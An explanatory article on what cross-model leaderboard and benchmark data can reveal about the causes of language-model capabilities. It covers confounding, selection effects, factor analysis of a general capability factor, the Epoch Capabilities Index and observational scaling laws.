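# What cross-model leaderboard data can reveal about the causes of AI capabilities

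## Public test scores and what a causal claim requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand multiple-choice questions scored by the share answered correctly. A leaderboard is a public table of many AI models' scores on the same benchmarks. Public leaderboards now cover thousands of language models, which learn from large bodies of text and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. Most people consult a leaderboard to choose a model. Researchers also use leaderboards to study why some models score higher than others, and how much of the difference came from computing power, data or technique.

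The most direct way to find out what causes a capability is to train a model twice and change one ingredient, which AI researchers call an ablation, but this gets expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that Granite 3 8B, a small model by current standards, cost about $10 million in all. Leaderboard data is free and draws on thousands of training runs that others have paid for. But nobody planned those runs as one experiment. Each developer picked its own data, size and method for its own reasons, so the scores are observational data, meaning that no researcher assigned those choices.

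The data can be arranged as a table with one row per model. One set of columns holds the benchmark scores. A second set describes how the developer made the model: its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the usual measure of size), the number of tokens (word fragments) it trained on, the data mixture (such as the shares of web text and code), the existing model it started from, if any, and its release date. A causal claim is about how something in the second set changes the benchmark scores.

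Leaderboard data includes much more detail about finished models than about how they were trained. In a copy of one leaderboard's table on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, the row for Matter-0.2-7B-DPO lists 7.242 billion parameters, a Mistral architecture, the label "chat model" and an average score of 8.9. The table also has columns for numerical precision and base model, but none for training tokens or data mixture.

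### Who runs the tests

That table belongs to the Open LLM Leaderboard, the largest of the sources that researchers use. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the leaderboard began when a team at the company tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible. Developers gave scores without the code to reproduce them, and usually with prompts that showed their own model at its best. So the team ran every model itself, with the same questions in the same order, on the same hardware and the same version of the testing software. Version 1 covered more than 7,500 models, all of them open, meaning that anyone could download their weights (the trained parameters). According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, the leaderboard leaves out closed models because their makers can change them without warning and outsiders cannot run them on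 their own machines.

In 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests because models had caught up with the human baseline on several of them and some developers had trained models on test material or something close to it. Version 2 had six harder benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, MuSR for reasoning over long passages, the hardest MATH problems, IFEval for following instructions, and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning and language tasks. In March 2025 burtenshaw declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" in a post on the company's site, but its archived results remain a standard dataset.

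Two problems with the version 1 scores could mislead anyone who uses them to infer causes. First, the software stopped reading answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the first colon. It therefore gave zero to several models, most of them from the developer 01.AI, that later did fairly well on much harder mathematics. A researcher comparing developers on GSM8K would have mistaken the effect of punctuation for a lack of mathematical skill. Second, version 1 averaged raw scores without accounting for guessing. Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing earns 50 on the two-option test, so version 2 rescales that test so that 50 or below counts as zero and 100 stays 100. B then leads by 5 to 2.

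The research group Epoch AI runs the Benchmarking Hub, which combines scores from its own tests with scores from outside leaderboards and other primary sources. The hub includes closed models, and Epoch AI tests only the chat version of each model, never the base version. It also repeats its tests, running most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Even so, its figures can differ from a developer's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributed the difference to test settings that developers often don't report. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on the same test, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because answers in the wrong format receive no credit.

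Epoch AI also combines each model's scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that the scores reflect a latent factor, an unmeasured quantity inferred from how scores rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it uses scores reported by developers, and its *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results. The index keeps each model's best score across settings such as thinking effort, so differences between models can partly reflect the settings they were run at.

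The third source, Artificial Analysis, is a company that tests open and closed models under identical conditions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, an average over nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Version 4.1.1 also had nine evaluations, but only four of those remain, in revised form. Artificial Analysis has dropped GPQA Diamond, for instance. One model's index value in version 4.1.1 therefore can't be compared with another model's value in version 5.0.1.

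### What developers disclose

Scores are easy to get, but a researcher also needs the second block of columns to say anything about causes. Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then tunes that model through instruction tuning, in which it imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. Many leaderboard entries are base models that someone other than the original developer has post-trained. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

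Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens thus takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. This counts the final run only. Epoch AI estimated that of some $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, about a tenth went into the final runs of released models; the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

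Compute has a special place because its effect is so regular. A compute scaling law is a formula of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Researchers typically fit such a curve to models they trained for the purpose, varying scale while keeping the rest of the recipe as constant as they can. This experiment supports a claim about what more compute does under that recipe. A plot of forty companies' models against their compute can look just as smooth without supporting the same claim, because the recipes change along with the compute. The formula also describes only loss, and benchmark scores may not follow loss in a simple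 way.

Most of these quantities are missing for the leading closed models. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Eight of the 13 scored zero on the five items about the data's properties, which include its size and its mixture of languages and subject areas. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Developers also disclose least about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most, so the gaps are not random, which makes causal claims even harder to support. Companies may also stop disclosing, as AI21 Labs did when it gave a compute figure in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

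Outsiders fill some of the gaps with estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database separate from the Hub, covered more than 3,000 models by September 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how Epoch AI estimates compute when the developer gives no figure. Epoch AI uses the hardware and how long it ran, or counts operations from the architecture and the amount of data. Where neither is possible, it may infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark performance with that of models whose compute is known. This last method is reasonable for tracking the industry's growth, but it is circular in a study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the compute estimates are themselves based on scores. Such a study should exclude those estimates.

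### Association, prediction and intervention

Suppose a researcher has the table, with its gaps, and wants to know whether training on a lot of computer code makes a model better at reasoning. That question can mean three different things.

One question about association is whether models with much code in their training data have higher scores than models with little. We can answer this for the models in the table by comparing the average scores of the two groups.

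Another question is what the next model will score, given what outsiders know about it. A variable can help predict the score without affecting it. Release date, for example, predicts scores well because later models tend to have more compute and newer methods, but delaying a release and changing nothing else would not improve the model. Such predictions hold up as long as developers keep following the practices that produced the old data.

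The third is about intervention: if a developer took one planned model and raised the share of code, leaving its other choices alone, how much would the score change? Statisticians write the average answer as

E[score | do(much code)] − E[score | do(little code)].

E stands for an average, and "do" means that somebody sets the amount of code. For the association question, we only sort models by the amount their makers happened to use. Developers need the third, causal answer to decide what to train on, as does anyone who wants to say how much of AI progress came from data.

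### Code data and the hidden role of compute

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Of twenty models, ten have a lot of code in their training data and ten have little. Code has no effect on the score, which depends only on compute. Every low-compute model scores 40 and every high-compute model scores 60. The laboratories with the most compute also tend to use more code.

| | Low compute (score 40) | High compute (score 60) | Average score |
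|---|---|---|---|
| Much code | 2 models | 8 models | 56 |
| Little code | 8 models | 2 models | 44 |

The code-heavy models lead by 12 points, which correctly answers the association question. The gap is also useful for prediction, since someone who knows only that a new model used a lot of code should guess 56, as long as the laboratories' habits stay the same. But it is wrong by the full 12 points as an answer to the intervention question. Both kinds of model score 40 with low compute and 60 with high compute, so a small developer that adds code to gain 12 points will still get 40.

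Compute is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading association. In this example, developers with big budgets buy more compute and also tend to train on more code. The share of high-compute models differs between the rows by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and high compute is worth 20 points, so the false gap is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The gap can be removed by taking the difference between code-heavy and code-light models at each level of compute, then averaging those differences. Both differences are zero here, so the average is also zero.

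Comparing models within compute groups removes the confounding only if the compute data are available and accurate. Suppose estimation errors put two of the eight high-compute, code-heavy models in the low-compute group. The code-heavy models in that group now score 40, 40, 60 and 60, an average of 50, against 40 for the code-light ones. The two errors have created a false ten-point effect of code. The same problem arises with any confounder missing from the data, and post-training quality is an obvious candidate.

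Comparing models at equal compute can also remove part of the effect being studied. If a developer adds code on top of its existing data, the number of training tokens rises, and so does training compute. Some of the benefit of adding code would then come from the extra compute, and a comparison at equal compute leaves that part out. This is appropriate if the researcher wants to know the value of code itself, but not if they want to know the value of the decision to add it.

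### Which models get into the table

Selection is a distortion that arises when a model's place in the data depends on things connected with its score. Every source above selects. The Open LLM Leaderboard took only open models, and its users chose which ones to submit. Epoch AI gives priority to leading models, and it drops a model from its index if it has fewer than four scores. Developers, for their part, seldom release their failures. (Relatedness is a further difficulty: many entries descend from the same base model, so a thousand rows hold far fewer than a thousand independent observations.)

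Leaving weak models off a leaderboard can also hide part of a real effect. Suppose instead that code does help. A plain model scores 40, much code adds 10 points, high compute adds another 10, and developers build equal numbers of all four combinations. If the leaderboard lists only models that score at least 50, it leaves out the plain ones. The remaining code-heavy models score 50 or 60, an average of 55, and the remaining code-light models all have high compute and score 50. The leaderboard shows a gap of 5 points, although the true effect of code is 10. Code and compute were unrelated among the models that developers built, but they are related among the listed models because a model needed at least one of them to score 50.

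### When the data cannot decide

A causal effect is identified if only one value for it is consistent with the data and the researcher's stated assumptions. In the twenty-model example, the effect of code is identified if we assume that compute is the only confounder, because each level of compute includes models of both kinds. If all ten code-heavy models had been high-compute and the other ten low-compute, the two groups would average 60 and 40. Code could then account for the whole 20-point difference, compute could account for all of it, or they could split it in any proportion, and each explanation would fit the averages perfectly. Adding a thousand models with the same pattern would make the averages more precise but would not show which explanation was right. A single low-compute, code-heavy model would be more informative than all of them, because it would score 60 if code accounted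 for the whole difference and 40 if compute did.

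## Correlations between benchmarks and the general capability factor

Benchmark scores, like code and compute, can be hard to separate in leaderboard data, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI measured this on 15 benchmarks with rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the same models. A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

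People's scores on different mental tests also correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. They usually explain it by a general ability that helps with every test. If language models have such an ability too, a developer who improves it will raise every benchmark score. But correlations can have other causes, and the methods used to summarise them cannot show which cause produced them.

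### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many benchmark scores with a few weighted sums. The researcher first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) With p benchmarks, the total variance is then p. Next comes a search for the weights w, with squares adding up to 1, that make the sum

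t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ

vary as much as possible from model to model, where z₁ to zₚ are one model's rescaled scores. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, and dividing the eigenvalue by p gives the component's share of the total.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, all the weights are equal and the first component's share is

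(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p.

If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance, compared with 10% if they are unrelated. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share that the first component can have. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the fact that the benchmarks correlate, and is not further evidence about why they do.

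Even random numbers produce some components that are larger than others. The usual safeguard is parallel analysis, in which researchers generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the real table's components that are larger than their random counterparts.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a guess about where the scores come from. In its simplest form, the rescaled score of model m on benchmark b is

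z(m, b) = λ(b) × f(m) + e(m, b).

Here f is the latent factor, one number per model. The loading λ measures how strongly scores on a benchmark depend on the factor. The error e captures influences specific to that benchmark, such as its answer format or mistakes in its answer key. If the errors on different benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings by finding the values whose products best match the observed correlations.

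PCA has no error term, so it treats all variance as shared, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis on whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to. For example, a software fault triggered by a colon gave some models zero on GSM8K. Factor analysis can assign the resulting variance to GSM8K's own error, while PCA includes some of it in the "capability" score.

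The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% to error. The common variance is the variance that all the factors together account for, and it is always smaller than the total variance. Some studies report the leading factor's share of the common variance and others report its share of the total, so the percentages are not comparable.

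### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and they concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". But 29 models are very few for this method, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. Nine of the 29 were also OpenAI models, either GPT-3 models or their instruction-tuned descendants.

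In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Based on a theory of human intelligence, they expected 12 tests to group into four abilities: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and quantitative knowledge. But the four-ability model produced negative variances for two of the abilities, which is impossible. The data did fit a model with one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the total variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

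The average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.73 across models. Tests given to people correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of subject knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac also point out that their tests were more reliable than those given to people. Models don't get tired, and many of the tests had hundreds of questions.

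### Why the factors have no unique meaning

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The average correlation in Burnell and colleagues' data was 0.56, so by the formula above, the first principal component of the same 27 tasks would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. One could describe the same data as a general factor plus some specialisation.

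This is possible because of rotation. Suppose that a model's mathematics score depends on an ability A, its coding score on a separate ability B, and that A and B are uncorrelated and vary equally. Now define two new quantities:

G = (A + B) / 2 and D = (A − B) / 2.

Suppose a model's mathematics score depends on one ability, A, and its coding score on another, B. The same scores can be described using a general ability, G, and a leaning towards mathematics, D, where A = G + D and B = G − D. Both descriptions predict exactly the same scores for every model, so more data cannot decide between them. With three or more factors, there are even more ways to choose the axes, and each divides the common variance differently.

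Analysts choose a factor rotation by convention. Burnell and colleagues used one that lets factors correlate and tries to give each task a high loading on only a few of them. This makes factors easier to name but tends to break up a general factor. A researcher then names each factor by reading the list of tasks with high loadings on it. A question such as "does more code in training raise the reasoning factor?" therefore has no definite answer until someone has chosen a rotation.

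The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors using Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. That threshold is low, since random data with 96 models and 12 benchmarks often had a largest eigenvalue well above 1 in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Parallel analysis, which bases its threshold on such random data, set it at 1.79. The largest eigenvalue in the real data was 9.53 and the next was 0.91, so parallel analysis kept one factor.

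### Why the first factor's share varies so much

Zhu's data, taken from Artificial Analysis in July 2026, covered 421 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting), but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used the same source for 156 models and 10 benchmarks and also found one factor. Kearns used 4,395 models' scores on 19 BBH subtasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used one of the smaller datasets, running a PCA on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

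| Study | Models | Tests | Leading component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of total variance, or 74.5% of common variance |

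Some of the spread comes from the method. The 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's data have an average correlation of 0.73, so a PCA would give the first component at least 75% of the variance. Their factor analysis gave 65.6% because it assigned some variance to errors and some to the knowledge-and-reading factor. Shares of common variance also depend on how many factors the analyst extracts, since a single factor accounts for 100% by definition. Zhu extracted three and got 74.5%, although parallel analysis supported only one. Keeping one row per base model raised that figure to 90.2%, and using ranks instead of scores raised it to 94.5%.

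Most models in Epoch AI's data have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. These estimates can make correlations look stronger or weaker than they are. Zhu avoided the problem by using only configurations with no missing scores, but that left 96 of 421, which may not be typical of the rest.

For anyone interested in causes, the most important influence on the correlations between benchmarks is the range of release dates. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated skills, and among models from any one year their scores are uncorrelated, with a variance of 25 on each. Half the models are from 2023 and average 30 on both benchmarks, and half are from 2025 and average 60 on both. Each group's average is 15 points from the overall mean of 45, which adds 15² = 225 to the variance of each benchmark and to their covariance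 (how much they vary together). The correlation across all the models is therefore 225 / 250 = 0.9. With six such benchmarks, the first principal component would explain 92% of the variance, compared with 17% among models from a single year.

Real data can also span a wide range of model capability. Epoch AI notes that METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

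Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date by fitting each benchmark to it and analysing what was left over. The general factor's share of common variance fell substantially, from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are also consistent with no drop. Removing everything that goes with release date also removes real progress.

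The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on AI evaluation, gives two reasons why studies find different numbers of factors: the population of models keeps changing, and the benchmark sets are too narrow to represent all cognitive tasks. Human intelligence researchers can sample from a fairly stable population, but the models on a leaderboard depend on what developers released in a given year.

### How much of the factor is model size

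If release date can create a general factor, so can anything else that raises many scores together. Model size is the obvious candidate, and every study that checked found a connection. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count itself. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to separate a general factor from six others, each specific to one benchmark. The general factor rose by 1.05 units for every tenfold increase in parameters. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rose by 0.52, and the other five barely changed.

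The general factor differs from the leaderboard average. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for differences between contributors and types of tuning. The two rankings were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for model scale, which earlier researchers mistook for an ability. His evidence is mixed. Size accounted for less than half (47%) of the variation in the factor. When he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still as high as the average between tests in people.

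He also fitted a model in which size influences the factors directly, and the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the common variance. This looks like strong support for his argument until one reads the comparison he ran without the size term. That model split the factor almost identically, into 41% and 37%. What the two models had in common was a logit transformation, which stretches out differences between scores near the top and bottom of the scale. So the transformation, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the factor. (In Zhu's data a logit transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.)

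The correlation between the general factor and parameter count fits two causal explanations. A larger network might have greater general ability, which raises all its scores. Or developers who can afford larger networks might also spend more on data and tuning for each separate skill.

### The logistic model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA and factor analysis work best when every model has taken every test, but benchmarks become too easy within a few years and developers stop using them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with a method from educational testing, which has to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

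score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The S-shaped function σ keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%, and the slope α determines how quickly they rise as capability passes difficulty.

A small example shows how the method links models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In this example, every slope is 1 and benchmark X has a difficulty of 0. Model K is tested only on X and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model M scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73. M also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, Y. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, Y's difficulty is one unit above M's capability, which makes it 2. Model N is tested only on Y and scores 50%, so its capability is also 2. N is therefore two units more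 capable than K, but this comparison depends entirely on M, the only model tested on both benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. The scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI now fits the statistical model with Bayesian methods, which also give a range of uncertainty for each estimate.

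On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit for a formula that gives each model only one number, but it is weaker evidence for one underlying ability, because the method assumes a single number from the start. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The estimates are also least certain for the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models fail them, and scores near zero show that a test is hard but don't show how hard it is.

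A model's specialisation shows up as errors in its predicted scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* addresses this by estimating separate capabilities from benchmarks in a single domain, such as mathematics or software.

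Zhu found another sign that a single number doesn't fully capture models' capabilities. He hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was small, and when he used decision-tree methods instead of linear ones, the average predicted better than the three factors.

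### One deep ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers invest in all of them because customers want models that can do everything. AI history has examples that resemble both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and, as a result, beat systems built for particular language tasks.

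The article's evidence for the contingent world is the second principal component. It has positive weights on benchmarks that require operating a computer or carrying out long tasks, and negative weights on two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, which is why it is named after Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If coding skill came from one deep ability, one would expect their mathematics to improve with it.

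This is weak evidence, as the article acknowledges. The component was borderline under parallel analysis, and it came from the table with filled-in gaps. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, filling its gaps from them will make the family look more distinctive than it is. Even a real second component would rule out only the most extreme deep world, where nothing but the general ability matters. A strong general ability with some specialisation on top would also produce a second component.

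The article gives more weight to the money developers spend on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. If skills transferred freely, developers would have less reason to pay for each industry separately. But they might also be buying those environments because practice in one industry helps with others, so this evidence is ambiguous too.

According to the article, a better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. If scores on it still followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep world. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, a set of multiple-choice visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models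 are too few to settle anything, and a weakness in reading images could explain the low figure. A more basic problem is that outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

### A general factor without a general ability

An invented example shows that a contingent world can produce everything the factor studies found. Models have six skills, and each skill has its own benchmark. A model's score on each is

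skill = budget + luck.

The budget is what the developer spends on every skill, and its variance across developers is 3. Luck has a variance of 1 and is independent for each skill. No skill affects another.

Each score has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. Any two skills share only the budget, so their covariance is 3 and their correlation is 3 / 4 = 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. The first principal component explains (1 + 5 × 0.75) / 6 = 79% of the variance, almost exactly Zhu's figure, and gives all six scores the same positive weight. The other five components explain about 4% each, so a researcher would keep only the first and see one strong general factor.

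Now a developer buys better data for one skill and raises its score by two points, a full standard deviation. The other five scores don't change. The model's score on the general component rises by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, because that component is a weighted sum of all six scores. An outsider who saw only the component would think the model had become a little more capable in general.

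The correlations would be exactly the same if the common element were a general ability instead of a budget, and so would the component, its weights and its share of the variance. The two cases differ only in how scores respond to an intervention. Training on one skill would also raise the other five scores if it raised a general ability, but not if the common element were a budget.

Measuring each developer's budget would help a little. If the correlations between benchmarks disappeared among developers who spent the same amount, that would be evidence against a general ability with causes other than budget. But a large budget could also pay for a general ability, and then holding budget constant would remove the correlations that ability produces.

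### The same dispute about people

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of human intelligence, g, in 1904, after noticing that schoolchildren who got good marks in one subject tended to get good marks in others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies PCA to 39 models from 2019 to 2025, treating them like people taking an intelligence test. Psychologists have never agreed on what g is, and two of their rival theories describe further ways a general factor could arise among language models.

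Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 onwards that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a large sample of them. If there are 100 elements and each test uses 80 chosen at random, two tests will share about 64. This gives a correlation of 64 / 80 = 0.8, even though no single element is general. For a language model, the elements might include understanding the question, keeping to the answer format and doing arithmetic without slips.

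Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops. Better reading makes mathematics easier to learn, for example, and mathematics might help with reasoning. Over time the abilities become correlated without any common cause. The equivalent for a language model would be that learning to code makes it easier to learn mathematics.

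These theories can all fit the same correlations, but they predict different results if a developer trains a model on extra mathematics and changes nothing else. Under Spearman's theory, other scores would improve only if the training raised g and not just skill at mathematics. Under Thomson's, the score on each benchmark would improve to the extent that the benchmark relies on the elements the training strengthened. Under van der Maas's, the gain would spread to the abilities that mathematics supports, perhaps only after further training. If the general factor is really the developers' budgets, only the mathematics score would change.

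## Predicting performance across model families

The factors behind leaderboard scores can help predict performance even if nobody knows what causes them. Developers usually predict how well a planned large model will perform by fitting a compute scaling law to smaller models from the same family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer builds with nearly the same recipe. But most open families have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. Combining families gives more data, but different families get very different results from similar amounts of compute. BLOOM, an early open model, used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs and scored 31% on MMLU, while Yi-6B used little more than a quarter as much compute and scored 64%.

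In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combine model families in an observational scaling law, which predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on standard benchmarks.

### The observational scaling law

The law starts by using PCA to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few components. Suppose for simplicity that there is only one, S. Within a family f, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

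S = θ_f × log C + ν_f.

Here θ_f is how fast the family gains capability as compute grows, and ν_f sets its level. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ from the previous section, then turns S into accuracy on the harder task:

accuracy = σ(P), where P = β × S + α.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

P = w_f × log C + b_f, where w_f = β × θ_f and b_f = β × ν_f + α.

Each family therefore has its own ordinary compute scaling law. But β and α are the same for every family, so researchers can estimate them from all the families together. They don't need to know the training compute, so they can include closed models such as GPT-4. This works only if two models with the same S have the same accuracy on the harder task, however their developers trained them, which is a strong assumption.

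Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. They did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores had more influence on the components. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, which accounted for over 90% of its variation. This fit is impressive for Pythia, which has eight sizes, but less so for a family with three, because a line will often fit three rising points that well.

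### Tests on stronger and later models

To test the law, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They began with tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", because small models score close to chance and larger ones suddenly do well. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones.

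With many models instead of the usual handful, the sudden jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. Many of the 47 models could already do the arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, so for those tasks the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks. On an additional task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the predictions missed the trend, possibly because none of the input benchmarks covers that skill.

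They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Most predictions held up well, although those for GSM8K without written reasoning were somewhat off. The test was fair because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet. It showed that the relationship between easy and hard tasks still held for later models. But the formulas took the new models' benchmark scores as inputs, so the test did not show that anyone could have predicted from compute how capable Llama 3.1 would be.

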